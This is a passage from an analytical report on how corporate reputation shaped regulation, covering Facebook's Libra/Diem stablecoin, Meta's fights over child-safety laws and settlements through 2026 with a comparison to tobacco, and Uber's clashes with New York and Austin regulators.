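Brad Sherman, one of Libra's fiercest critics, said, "I am not here to be anti-Facebook." He objected to all cryptocurrencies, which he believed would help drug dealers and tax evaders and weaken American sanctions. Blaine Luetkemeyer, a Republican, worried that the association might later replace some of the dollars in the reserve with Chinese yuan. Zuckerberg said it would be reasonable for regulators to require that the reserve consist mainly of dollars.

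Hearings gave Facebook access to members of Congress, but few members seem to have changed their minds about Libra. Marcus spoke to the Senate committee on 16 July. He spoke to the House committee the next day, according to SIFMA's *House Financial Services Committee Hearing on Facebook's Digital Currency* (2019). Zuckerberg's hearing lasted about six hours, but members spent much of that time on political advertising, child abuse images, vaccines and diversity. Patrick McHenry, the House committee's senior Republican, had defended innovation in his opening statement. Afterwards he said he was not sure anyone had learned anything new, according to the Office of Rep. Sylvia Garcia's *Zuckerberg's testimony left lawmakers just as concerned about libra* (2019).

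### Partners leave, and Libra becomes Diem

Seven of the 28 founding members had left by then: PayPal, Visa, Mastercard, Stripe, Booking Holdings, eBay and Mercado Pago. Ann Wagner read their names to Zuckerberg, who thought they had left because the project was risky and had drawn heavy scrutiny. In July, Schatz had told Marcus that some members privately shared the senators' doubts but feared being left out because of Facebook's market power.

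In October 2019, before Visa, Mastercard and Stripe left Libra, Senators Schatz and Brown wrote to the heads of the three companies, warning that those that joined could expect regulators to look closely at all their payment business. This gave the companies a reason to leave, because their main source of income depended on regulators' goodwill, while Libra was only an experiment. The departures fit the idea that partners abandon a discredited company, but the senators also cited the risk of money laundering and financial instability. Visa might have left a similar project run by a company with a better reputation after the same warning.

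The association then gave up most of the features that had alarmed officials. It dropped the coin based on a basket of currencies, which removed the most obvious challenge to national currencies. It also agreed to restrict who could run the network and to prevent people from using the coin in decentralised finance, where software handles loans and trades without a bank. It took the name Diem in December 2020 and moved its main operations from Switzerland to the United States in May 2021. Ledger Insights notes that Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell was by then speaking about stablecoins in a much more balanced way.

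Those changes were still not enough. In a November 2024 post, republished in Digital Money Box's *How The Fed Put a Hit on Facebook's Libra*, Marcus wrote that Powell was ready to allow a small pilot in 2021 until the Treasury secretary, Janet Yellen, warned that approving it would be "political suicide". He said the Federal Reserve's general counsel then called the participating banks and read each of them a statement that the Fed could not stop them from going ahead but was not comfortable with a launch.

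Marcus was not in the room with Yellen and Powell, and tells readers to take that part of the story "with a grain of salt". He also has an obvious interest in blaming politics instead of the product. But Diem's chief executive, Stuart Levey, had given a similar account of the outcome in January 2022, saying regulators had responded well to the design but made clear in discussions that the project could not proceed. Diem sold its assets to Silvergate, a California bank that served cryptocurrency companies, for about $200 million, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Meta's USDC Comeback* (2026).

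### Did distrust sink Libra?

Officials did not stop other stablecoins in those years. USDC, issued by the company Circle, was already in use when Facebook announced Libra, and it kept growing. Tether, the issuer of the largest stablecoin, had a worse record than Facebook on what mattered most to holders, which was whether the issuer had the money to back its coins. In 2021 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US derivatives regulator, fined Tether $41 million for misleading claims that dollars fully backed its coins. Tether paid the fine and kept operating, so a bad reputation was not enough to keep a stablecoin off the market.

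Facebook differed from Tether in size as well as reputation. Fortune (2019) pointed out that a currency with 2.4 billion potential users could threaten the financial system from its first day. Mark Carney, the governor of the Bank of England, told the British parliament that Libra could not launch first and leave the authorities to work out the rules afterwards. Smaller stablecoins had grown that way. A company with as many users and no scandals would probably have faced the same demand, and the concern about stability was not just an excuse to punish Facebook. USDC, whose issuer Circle had nothing like Facebook's bad reputation, fell to $0.88 in 2023 after the failure of Silicon Valley Bank, which held some of its reserves.

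Some of the opposition predated the hearings. According to Fortune, Marcus described the early design to Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin in the spring of 2019, and Mnuchin replied, "I hate everything about this." He could have meant Facebook, the currency or both.

The redesign is better evidence for the reputational explanation. If officials had objected only to the currency, their opposition should have weakened as the association removed the features they disliked. It did weaken at the Federal Reserve, if Marcus is right about Powell. But the redesign could not change Facebook's involvement. Yellen's reported warning is also a good example of associative risk, because it was about the political damage from approving the project and came after the technical discussions had gone fairly well.

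Even so, the redesign changed neither Facebook's size nor its reputation, and officials could have feared either. By 2021, Facebook had also faced new controversies after Cambridge Analytica, and Yellen had replaced Mnuchin at the Treasury, although Powell still chaired the Federal Reserve. The original Libra would most plausibly have failed under any large technology company, because it combined enormous reach with a new currency outside government control. Diem was a much more ordinary product, and distrust of Facebook probably mattered more to its failure. That conclusion depends heavily on Marcus's second-hand account.

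Facebook kept its access to officials throughout but had little control over regulators' terms. The company and its partners repeatedly changed the currency to suit regulators and still did not get permission to launch it.

### Meta's return to stablecoins

Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021, a few months before Diem ended. It began exploring stablecoins again in 2025, when the Trump administration was friendlier to the industry and Congress was about to pass a stablecoin law. That June, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Zuckerberg about reports of this work. Warren and Blumenthal (2025) separated the two kinds of objection more clearly than most members of Congress had in 2019. They first described the dangers of any big technology company issuing money, including surveillance, unfair competition and public bailouts. They then called the idea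 "an especially concerning prospect for Meta", citing the company's record on children, scams, privacy and competition.

Meta replied that it had no plans to issue a stablecoin. Its communications director, Andy Stone, repeated the denial in February 2026, according to Ledger Insights' *Meta starts supporting stablecoin creator payouts*. *Meta quietly rolls out stablecoin payments* (Kubinec and Weiss, 2026) reports that the company began paying some creators in Colombia and the Philippines in USDC on 29 April 2026. The creators supply their own wallets, and Meta does not convert the coins into local currency. One of Meta's partners expected the service to reach more than 160 countries by the end of the year.

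This arrangement avoids most of what Congress objected to in 2019. Meta runs neither the currency nor the reserve, so it does not need officials to approve a new form of money. Meta's caution may be a lasting effect of Libra, but there are simpler explanations. USDC already works, and companies with no comparable scandal have also chosen existing coins. Kubinec and Weiss mention that Shopify, which runs software for online shops, lets merchants accept USDC. Western Union, by contrast, plans its own stablecoin, but moving money is already its main business.

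In a letter of 6 May 2026, Warren (2026) again raised Libra, along with Meta's record on child exploitation and privacy, and asked the company to promise never to issue its own currency. Warren was the senior Democrat on a committee that Republicans controlled, so she could demand answers but had little power to stop the payments. By August, advertisers could pay Meta in USDC too, with an outside company converting the coins. *Meta Ads introduces stablecoin payment options* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes the company as saying, "Meta does not issue, sell or custody stablecoins."

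## Meta and child-safety law, 2021 to 2026

In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal began publishing stories drawn from internal Facebook documents, including the company's research on Instagram and teenagers. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, had copied the documents before leaving, and testified to a Senate subcommittee on 5 October. Facebook renamed itself Meta later that month. Over the next five years it lost two jury trials over harm to young users and agreed to pay American states up to $17 billion. In August 2026 the House and Senate were still arguing over the main federal bill that followed Haugen's testimony.

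### What Haugen disclosed

In a 2019 internal presentation, Instagram's researchers wrote that the app made body-image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. In another study, among teenagers who reported suicidal thoughts, 13% of British users and 6% of American users traced the wish to kill themselves to Instagram.

Facebook accepted that the documents were real but disputed the Journal's reading of them. Its head of research wrote that the one-in-three figure covered only girls who already had body-image problems, and that some of the studies involved as few as 40 teenagers. On 11 of the 12 problems in one survey, including loneliness and anxiety but not body image, girls who struggled with the problem more often said that Instagram helped than that it made things worse.

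Facebook's objection to the method was fair, because teenagers may be wrong about whether an app made them unhappy or helped them. But the company had studied a possible harm to children and kept the results to itself. Six months before Haugen testified, Mark Zuckerberg had told Congress that using social apps to connect with other people could be good for mental health. Legislators now had a reason to doubt what Facebook told them about its products, even if the harm was smaller than the headlines suggested.

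The company also tried to divide its critics. According to the Wall Street Journal report carried in Fox Business' *Facebook's pushback*, its Washington team began making calls the day after Haugen went public. The team told Republicans that she was trying to help Democrats and gave Democratic staff a different message.

### Unanswered calls and unfilled jobs

Politico interviewed congressional aides that October about their dealings with Facebook. Raw Story's *Lawmakers 'fed up' with Facebook send tech company's lobbyists scrambling*, a summary of the Politico article, reports that some offices had begun ignoring the company's messages or had banned its lobbyists. Crystal Patterson, who had just left Facebook's lobbying team, said aides were sceptical even when the company brought good news about changes they had wanted. One aide said "no one cares about Facebook's opposition to legislation."

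This is unusually direct evidence of lost access, because it comes from the people who decide whether to meet with the company. But the aides spoke anonymously, and several worked on efforts to regulate technology companies, so their offices were probably less receptive to Facebook than most. The same aide also said that the company had had little influence for years and had little left to lose. Haugen's disclosures seem to have worsened a decline that was already well under way.

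Democratic lobbyists were avoiding the company too. Patterson took a job managing its relations with congressional Democrats in February 2021, left within the year, and told the Wall Street Journal that working for Facebook was "almost like a scarlet letter". The Week's *'It's almost like a scarlet letter'*, which reports the Journal's findings, also quotes Katie Harbath, a former Republican employee, who said Democrats' attitude to the company changed with Donald Trump's victory in 2016. Others mentioned 2019, when Facebook refused to remove a video edited to make Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, look drunk. A Facebook spokesman denied that the company had trouble hiring.

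Yet Meta spent almost a year looking for a prominent Democrat to lead its lobbying without finding one. Many candidates turned it down, The Information reported, and the company gave the job back to Kevin Martin, a Republican. McDonnell and Werner apply the idea of associative risk to politicians, but these lobbyists apparently feared a similar risk to their own careers. Their refusals would have reduced Meta's access further, since companies hire such people largely for their connections to officials.

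### The Kids Online Safety Act

Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, led the subcommittee that heard Haugen. In February 2022 they introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA). Its central clause was a duty of care, a legal obligation on platforms to take reasonable steps when designing features to prevent certain harms to minors, such as eating disorders and compulsive use. The Federal Trade Commission could take action against a company that broke the duty.

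The Senate passed the bill 91–3 in July 2024. Microsoft and Elon Musk's X lobbied for it openly, while Meta and Google "quietly opposed" it, according to *Kids online safety act parent advocates* (2024). The bill then died in the House without a vote, which suggests that Meta's opposition still had some influence.

It is hard to establish how much of that was Meta's doing. *Kids online safety act minors age verification kosa* reports that Republican leaders in the House said they feared the bill would restrict free expression. Civil liberties groups shared this fear, and some of them had much worse relations with Meta than with the bill's sponsors. In December 2024 the sponsors rewrote parts of the bill with X's help, and Musk endorsed it, but the House leaders still did not change their position. Musk's views mattered to them at the time, which suggests that the objection about free expression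 was more than a cover for Meta's lobbying. Meta got the result it wanted, and its allies on this point did not need to like or believe the company to oppose the bill.

When House Republicans revived the bill in November 2025, they left out the duty of care, saying their version could survive a court challenge. Fortune (2026) reports that a House committee approved the package containing it, the KIDS Act, in March 2026 by 28 votes to 24, along party lines. The committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat then agreed on a new text, according to Bernard's (2026) *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*. The full House passed it on 29 June by 267 votes to 117. This was the first time any version of KOSA had passed the House, according to Straight Arrow News' *Parents get tools, critics see risks in House online safety bill*.

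Blackburn and Blumenthal rejected the KIDS Act the same day. In a statement from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026), they called the bill "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" because it lacked the duty of care. On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved its own package, which would require companies to "exercise reasonable care" to prevent harm to minors, according to *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* (Birnbaum, 2026). *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act* (Hagen, 2026) reports that the vote sent KOSA to the Senate floor while the two chambers still disagreed.

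Meta had changed its own position two weeks before the House vote. The Nexus of Privacy's *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills* quotes the campaign group Fight for the Future, which said on 17 June that Meta had dropped its opposition to KOSA the day before. The group said this followed reports that the White House was packaging the bill with two measures Meta had lobbied for, one requiring app stores to check users' ages and the other overriding state AI laws with a federal law. Fight for the Future opposes KOSA and wanted to embarrass its supporters, so its account of Meta's motive needs some caution. But the timing is suggestive, and accepting a child-safety law in return for fewer rules on AI would make sense for Meta.

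The House passed a bill after years of refusing to, but this is a poor test of whether Meta had lost its power to block legislation. The bill was weaker than the one that had died, and Meta was no longer fighting it. The missing duty of care suited Meta, but House Republicans had their own reason to drop it, since federal judges had already blocked several state laws on children's use of the internet.

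### Britain, Australia and the US states

Britain and Australia passed stricter laws than the United States, though all three were dealing with the same company and the same disclosures. The British government had published a draft of its Online Safety Bill four months before the Journal's first story, so Haugen's disclosures did not prompt it. She did give evidence to the parliamentary committee examining the draft. In 2022 a coroner found that posts on Instagram and Pinterest had contributed to the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had killed herself. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023. It requires platforms to protect children from harmful content, and the regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue.

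Meta had some influence on one part of the Act. The bill gave Ofcom the power to make messaging services scan for images of child abuse, which WhatsApp, owned by Meta, said it could not do without breaking the encryption that keeps messages private. WhatsApp and Signal, a rival run by a non-profit foundation, both threatened to leave Britain rather than comply. The power stayed in the Act, but a minister told Parliament in September 2023 that Ofcom would use it only where scanning was technically feasible. This looks like platform power, since millions of British voters used WhatsApp every day. Signal's support also meant that ministers did not have to rely on Meta's word alone about the engineering.

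Australia went further in November 2024, when its parliament banned children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms, about a week after the bill was introduced. Meta had asked legislators to wait for the results of a government trial of age-checking technology, but they refused. The ban took effect in December 2025, with fines of up to A$49.5 million for platforms that fail to take reasonable steps to enforce it. Meta also had problems in Australia beyond its reputation. Earlier in 2024, it had announced that it would stop paying Australian publishers for news, and Rupert Murdoch's newspapers then campaigned for an age limit.

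Meta's reputation was poor in all three countries, so that can't explain why only the United States failed to pass a national law. Differences between the political systems explain more. The British and Australian governments controlled their lower houses, and neither country has a constitutional protection for speech as strong as the First Amendment. In the United States, a few House leaders could stop a bill that 91 senators had supported.

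American state legislatures were less hesitant than Congress, but courts stopped many of their laws. California's legislature voted unanimously in 2022 to make online services design their products with children in mind, and a federal judge blocked the law the following year. Judges struck down laws in Arkansas and Ohio that required parents' consent for children's accounts. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, brought all three challenges. Other laws have survived so far. In August 2025, for example, the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce an age-check law while NetChoice's challenge continued.

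Such a lawsuit carries little associative risk, because judges do not face elections over ties to Meta. The association brings the case in its own name, and the argument is about the Constitution, not whether Instagram hurts teenagers. Meta could therefore avoid a law even after losing almost every vote in a state legislature.

### Moving the age check to the app stores

In November 2023 Meta began calling for a law that would require app stores, in practice Apple's and Google's, to get a parent's approval before anyone under 16 downloaded an app. Meta argued that parents could then decide in one place instead of separately for each app, and that Apple and Google already collected the necessary information when a family set up a phone.

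Utah passed the first such law in March 2025, and Texas and Louisiana followed within months. Under the Utah law, the app store sorts users into four age groups, links each child's account to a parent's and gets the parent's consent to each download or purchase. It then tells the app's developer the user's age group. Apple and Google lobbied against the approach, as *House lawmakers online safety bills kids act* reports, while Meta and Spotify supported it. A federal version, the App Store Accountability Act, passed a House committee by 26 to 23 in March 2026, according to Fortune.

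Meta's clearest success in shaping child-safety law was offering state legislatures a bill that put most of the work on two rivals. By 2023 Meta was unlikely to persuade any legislature that children needed no more protection, but legislatures had not decided who should have to provide it. The bill looked tough and appealed to conservatives who wanted parents to decide. Campaigners with better reputations than Meta's also helped. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Meta was helping to fund the Digital Childhood Alliance, a coalition of family and child-safety groups that lobbied for such laws.

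However, the legislators had their own reasons for supporting the idea. Since 2023, Utah had been passing child-safety laws that Meta disliked, and the sponsors there needed little persuasion from Meta that parents should control what their children download.

The courts have been as suspicious of these laws as of the earlier ones. In December 2025 a federal judge in Austin, Robert Pitman, blocked the Texas law days before it was due to take effect. He compared it to requiring every bookshop to check each customer's age at the door and get a parent's permission before selling a child any book. Texas appealed. The challengers included the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Apple and Google, so Meta's rivals were fighting its preferred law in court, as NetChoice had fought the laws Meta opposed.

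### Two verdicts and a settlement

Juries began to reach verdicts against Meta in March 2026. On 24 March, a New Mexico jury ordered the company to pay $375 million in a case alleging it had failed to protect children from online predators, according to Claims Journal (2026). The next day, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed addictive features that harmed a young woman, known in court as KGM. Newswav's *Meta, TikTok settle bombshell case over children's mental health crisis* puts the damages at about $6 million. The sum was trivial for either company, but thousands of similar claims were pending. Meta appealed in July. In August, a judge in the New Mexico case ordered it to pay another $567 million after finding that its platforms were a public nuisance, according to WSB-TV's *Meta to pay $567M fine in kids' mental health case* (2026).

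The verdicts do not seem to have ended Meta's access to lawmakers in Washington. On 26 March, the day after the Los Angeles verdict, Zuckerberg attended a meeting in the office of John Thune, the Republican leader of the Senate. A photograph of him leaving appears in Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026), but the caption does not give the topic of the meeting.

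A larger trial opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August. Four of the 29 states that had sued Meta together in 2023 went first. Meta had told the court that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion, a figure legal experts thought unlikely or even impossible (Ortutay and Chan, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). Eight days into the trial, before Zuckerberg had testified, Meta agreed to settle with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas made a separate deal worth more than $1 billion (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026).

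Meta admitted no wrongdoing but accepted rules that were stricter than anything Congress had been considering. California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main ones, which still needed a judge's approval:

- Users under 18 get two hours a day on the apps and none between midnight and 6am, unless a parent lifts the limits.
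- Meta sends them no notifications overnight or during school hours, unless someone changes the default.
- Meta hides the number of likes from them and bans filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.
- Meta must work out which of its users are under 18 and which are under 13.
- An independent auditor checks whether Meta is complying.

The guaranteed payments total about $12.2 billion over ten years, including $459 million for separate claims over Facebook data shared with outsiders, according to PPC Land. That is roughly $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue. The states get about $5 billion more only if Meta's main rivals accept similar restrictions and make comparable payments. Meta's limits would then tighten to one hour a day, with a block from 10pm to 7am.

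That last condition gives 47 states a large financial reason to pursue TikTok and YouTube. Meta argues in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that teenagers who face limits on one app move to another. This is probably true, and Meta would lose users this way if it were the only company with limits. The states had no obvious reason to make part of their money depend on other companies' behaviour, so Meta probably bargained for the clause. In *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said that Meta was trying to move the whole industry to strict age verification and that "It might work."

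Meta also kept much of what makes its apps hard to stop using, including infinite scroll. Teenagers can have a feed that does not use their personal data, but only if they switch to it. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University pointed out to Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, that few people change their default settings. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who had testified in the trial, told PBS that the deal "allows Meta to define harm". The auditor can report concerns directly to the states, and Meta must draw up a plan to correct any serious weakness, but Meta does not otherwise have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

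Meta accepted the rules under legal pressure rather than simply writing them itself. It had fought the case since 2023 and settled when the alternative was more damaging evidence and an unpredictable jury. The settlement also defeated part of its app-store strategy. According to ChannelNews' *Meta Agrees to Sweeping New Safety Rules For Teenagers*, Meta can use age signals from Apple and Google but has to build and test its own age-checking system.

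The settlement also avoided the constitutional problem that had protected Meta from state laws. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jackson that, because Meta consented, it is unclear whether anyone can challenge the terms in court, even users whose access the terms restrict. NetChoice could have sued if a legislature had imposed the same terms.

### Chatbots and the rules for AI

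Meta faced a similar controversy over its AI products in August 2025, when Reuters published extracts from an internal document that set out what the company's chatbots were allowed to say. Under these rules, a chatbot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages a mistake and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

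Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation the next day. Within weeks 44 attorneys general had written to Meta and other AI companies about children's safety, and the Federal Trade Commission had ordered seven companies, including Meta, to explain how they tested their chatbots' effects on minors. In January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built parental controls.

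The political reaction soon extended to companies that had nothing to do with Meta's document. Birnbaum reports that the Senate package of August 2026 would require AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to offer "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's chatbot use. Other companies' chatbots had also caused scandals by then, so Meta was only partly responsible.

There is also some evidence that anger over child safety affected a broader debate about AI. In July 2025, a month before the Reuters report, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Blackburn, who led the effort, said that Congress could not stop states from protecting their citizens until it had passed laws like KOSA. Her experience with social media companies seems to have made her unwilling to trust the technology industry with a period of light regulation. But many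 Republican governors opposed the moratorium because it would have taken power from the states, and the vote went against every AI company, including those with no social network.

Meta kept its place in the White House's discussions of AI. *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026) reports that in September 2026, about a month after the $17 billion settlement, Zuckerberg joined other technology leaders in signing Donald Trump's "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", a voluntary pact on AI safeguards. This is close to a direct test of whether a consumer scandal shuts a company out of talks on other safety rules, and with this administration it did not. Zuckerberg had spent two years cultivating Trump, and Meta had given $1 million to his inaugural fund and $5 million towards his White House ballroom.

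But being welcome at the White House did not always get Meta what it wanted. Zuckerberg visited the Oval Office on 2 April 2025, while Meta was urging Trump and his advisers to settle the Federal Trade Commission's competition case against it, according to Axios (2025). Hawley announced the same day that another former employee would testify against the company. The case still went to trial less than two weeks later, and Meta had to win it in court.

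### Super PACs and the Democrats

Weeks after the chatbot report, Meta announced its first super PACs. It put $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project, which would back state candidates friendly to the industry, and $20 million into a group for California. The project promised to support candidates who favoured AI development and wanted parents to control how their children used apps and AI. Supporters of the app-store bills also promoted them mainly as a way to give parents control.

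The money also went to separate super PACs for each party. Making Our Tomorrow supported Democrats and another supported Republicans, Common Dreams reports. In California, Meta's group spent about $1.2 million in 2026 to help Xavier Becerra, the Democratic candidate for governor, including through advertisements, according to Anastasakos. Meta had been unable to hire a prominent Democrat in 2021.

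Some Democrats also accepted Meta's direct donations. According to contributions.fyi's *Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the company's traditional PAC gave $663,200 to 148 current members of Congress between 2021 and 2026, with 46% of the money going to 63 Democrats. The figures show that quite a few Democrats found a tie to Meta tolerable. They can't show whether Democrats became warier after Haugen, because they cover only people still in Congress and leave out anyone who refused. The total was about a hundredth of what Meta committed to its super PACs.

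The super PACs returned $25 million of Meta's money in July and August 2026, the New York Times found, and a spokesperson would describe this only as "adjustments". Unlike McDonnell and Werner's refunds, which came from politicians who did not want a company's money, these came from groups that Meta itself had funded. The Oakland trial was approaching, and Meta may have decided that election spending would draw attention to it. But *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that other AI investors' super PACs also cut back before the midterms, so the growing unpopularity of AI and data centres may be a better explanation than child safety.

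Democrats were also undecided about how to treat the industry. Before the elections, Democrats on several House committees were considering which companies to investigate if they won a majority, according to a news report that Representative Ted Lieu's office republished. One consultant warned them that they would need the support of powerful business leaders to win the presidency in 2028, an argument that applies whether or not they trust Zuckerberg.

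### The tobacco comparison

Journalists compared Haugen's testimony with the tobacco hearings almost immediately. Gordon (2021), in *Big Tobacco wars hint at how long Congress could take*, asked whether real change would follow this time. In April 1994, the heads of the seven largest American tobacco companies told a House subcommittee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Internal documents soon showed that the companies' scientists had known for decades that it was. Yet Congress did not give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) power to regulate cigarettes until June 2009.

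Tobacco companies could still block rules for much of that time. They sued when the FDA tried to regulate cigarettes under its existing powers in 1996. In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never given the agency that authority. A tough Senate bill failed in 1998 after the industry spent about $40 million on advertisements against it. The companies had less success against the states. In November 1998 the largest ones agreed to pay 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop marketing to children.

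Meta's dispute has so far followed a similar path to tobacco's, with a whistleblower and public hearings, then stalemate in Congress, victories in court and a settlement with the states. The time from hearings to settlement was about four and a half years for tobacco and just under five for Meta. The tobacco companies also worried that rivals outside the settlement would undercut them. If the companies that settled lost enough market share, their agreement reduced payments to states that had failed to pass and enforce laws making those rivals pay too. Meta's deal enlists the states in much the same way, but it rewards them for binding its rivals instead of penalising them for failing to.

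Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro and the market leader, then broke with the rest of the industry. By 2001 it was calling for FDA regulation, and it supported the law that passed in 2009. The health researchers Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone studied its internal documents and found that the company wanted regulation partly to repair an image that was hurting its share price, employee morale and political influence. Philip Morris negotiated over the bill with the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, one of its main opponents.

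The final law suited Philip Morris in several ways. The FDA could lower the nicotine in cigarettes but could not remove it completely or ban cigarettes. New limits on advertising made it harder for other brands to catch up with Marlboro, which is why competitors called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". But not every clause that helped the company was evidence of its influence. Congress banned fruit and sweet flavours but exempted menthol, and one of the biggest beneficiaries was Lorillard, which made the leading menthol brand and opposed the bill. Health groups also accepted some of the limits on the FDA because they expected to get no law without them.

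Philip Morris helped shape the law without regaining much trust. The sponsors could use its support whether or not they believed what it said about smoking, because it was admitting something against its apparent interest and because a divided industry was easier to beat. The company first had to give up a great deal, including the claim that its product might be harmless and its opposition to any federal regulator.

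Meta has conceded less than Philip Morris did. It still denies that it harmed teenagers, and it dropped its opposition to KOSA only when the bill might pass alongside other laws it wanted. The White House also wants Meta's cooperation on AI, which gives the company something to trade that Philip Morris never had. Meta may therefore be able to influence a child-safety law sooner than Philip Morris influenced a tobacco law, and with fewer admissions. However, the more openly Meta links child safety to preemption of AI laws, the easier it becomes for opponents of either one to attack both.

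## Uber and city regulators, 2014 to 2026

Uber runs an app that matches passengers with drivers it treats as self-employed. It fought New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, twice over a limit on the number of ride-hailing vehicles. Uber won in July 2015, but in August 2018, after a year of scandals at the company, the city council passed a limit. This sequence suggests that the scandals weakened Uber's power to block rules, although much else had changed in New York between the two fights, and Uber had already lost a public vote in Austin, Texas, before the scandals began.

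### New York in 2015

New York's council was considering two bills that summer. According to WNYC's *The Fight Between City Hall And Uber*, one would have required a study of the rise in for-hire vehicles. The other would have limited new licences until the study ended or until the end of August 2016, whichever came first. The number of licensed black cars, which included most Uber vehicles, had grown from about 10,000 to more than 28,000 in 18 months. Lemire (2015), in *Battle between NY mayor, Uber heats up on eve of vote*, reported that Uber alone dispatched 25,000 cars, in a city with 13,000 yellow taxis.

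Uber turned its customers against the mayor. It added a "de Blasio" view to the app, which showed waits of 25 minutes under the cap, and asked users to email the mayor. It offered free rides to protests and argued in television advertisements that the cap would hurt minority neighbourhoods outside Manhattan, where people often struggled to get a yellow taxi. It also accused City Hall of protecting taxi owners who had donated to de Blasio. Several celebrities supported the company, Quartz reported, and so did Governor Andrew Cuomo, who often clashed with the mayor.

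Kokalitcheva (2015) reported in *Uber wins round 1 in fight with NYC mayor* that the city dropped the cap the day before the vote and settled for a four-month study. Uber had won by drawing as much public attention to the issue as it could, although quiet politics usually favours business. De Blasio's disapproval rating rose from 40% in May to a record 44% in early August, according to Fortune (2015). The rise was small and may have had other causes, but it gave politicians a reason to be careful with Uber.

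The city published its study in January 2016 and attributed most of the recent slowdown in Manhattan traffic to deliveries, construction and a growing population. That left de Blasio with little evidence for reviving the cap.

### Austin's vote on fingerprints, 2016

Austin's council voted in December 2015 to require ride-hailing drivers to pass fingerprint background checks. Uber and its rival Lyft said their own checks, which used names and other records, were good enough. They collected signatures to force a referendum on replacing the council's rules with ones they preferred, and spent more than $8 million on the campaign. They lost the vote on 7 May 2016 by 56% to 44%, and both stopped operating in the city two days later.

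Uber's platform power failed in Austin almost a year before the company's worst scandals. Uber had a harder case to make to users there than in New York, where it could say that the mayor wanted to make people wait longer for a car. In Austin it was asking users to reject a safety check on their drivers, and opponents could say that Uber and Lyft were trying to write their own rules.

A year later, Uber got the rules it wanted in Austin from the state instead of the city. In May 2017, Texas replaced local ride-hailing rules with a state law that required background checks but not fingerprints, and Uber and Lyft returned that month. Legislators passed the law while Uber was in the news for a series of scandals. Many Texas Republicans wanted to stop liberal cities from regulating business in general, so they had reason to support the law even if they didn't trust Uber.

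### The scandals of 2017

In January 2017 hundreds of thousands of people deleted their Uber accounts, after the company appeared to undercut a taxi strike at a New York airport in protest at Donald Trump's travel ban. In February Susan Fowler, a former engineer, described sexual harassment that managers had excused. Travis Kalanick, the co-founder and chief executive, resigned in June, and Dara Khosrowshahi replaced him. In November Uber admitted that it had spent a year concealing the theft of data on 57 million customers and drivers.

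For regulators, the most important scandal was Greyball, which the New York Times exposed in March 2017. Uber had used this software to keep officials from observing its service and gathering evidence against it in places where it was breaking local rules. Uber banned the practice that April, according to Uber London's *Appellant's Skeleton Argument* (2018), a summary of its case in a later court appeal. The harassment reflected badly on Uber's managers, but it gave officials no particular reason to doubt the information they received. After the exposure of Greyball, officials who had tested the service and found nothing wrong could no longer rely on the result.

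### New York in 2018

The New York City Council voted 39 to 6 on 8 August 2018 to freeze new licences for ride-hailing vehicles for a year (Fleishman, 2018, *New York Freezes Ride-Sharing Vehicles, Orders Minimum Wage for Uber, Lyft Drivers*). Gothamist's *New York City Council Passes Year-Long Cap On Uber* (2018) adds that the freeze exempted wheelchair-accessible cars. The same package set minimum pay for drivers. The city extended the freeze when the year ended.

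Uber fought the bill by emailing millions of customers, spending $1 million on advertisements and arguing again that black passengers outside Manhattan relied on it because taxis refused them. It also proposed congestion pricing, a charge on all vehicles entering the busiest streets, as a better way to reduce traffic. These details come from a New York Times report carried in Pulse's *This time it's Uber on the defensive in battle with New York*.

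This time few people rallied to Uber. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that many customers now viewed the company negatively, and that Kalanick's critics inside it blamed him for leaving it without allies. Karen Koslowitz, a council member who voted for the cap, said, "Uber lies. Uber really lies." But the grievance she gave was from 2015, when Uber put out fliers saying that she wanted to kill 10,000 jobs. Uber's drivers, who had helped it win that year, now supported the cap. They stood to gain from having fewer competitors, and Uber had cut fares at least twice since then. So some of Uber's most important losses of support came from its lobbying and its driver pay, and would probably have happened without the scandals of 2017.

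The city also had a much stronger case than before:

- **Vehicles and traffic.** The number of for-hire vehicles had risen from about 63,000 in 2015 to more than 100,000. A 2017 study by Bruce Schaller, a former city transport official, found that ride-hailing had added hundreds of millions of miles of driving to New York's streets.
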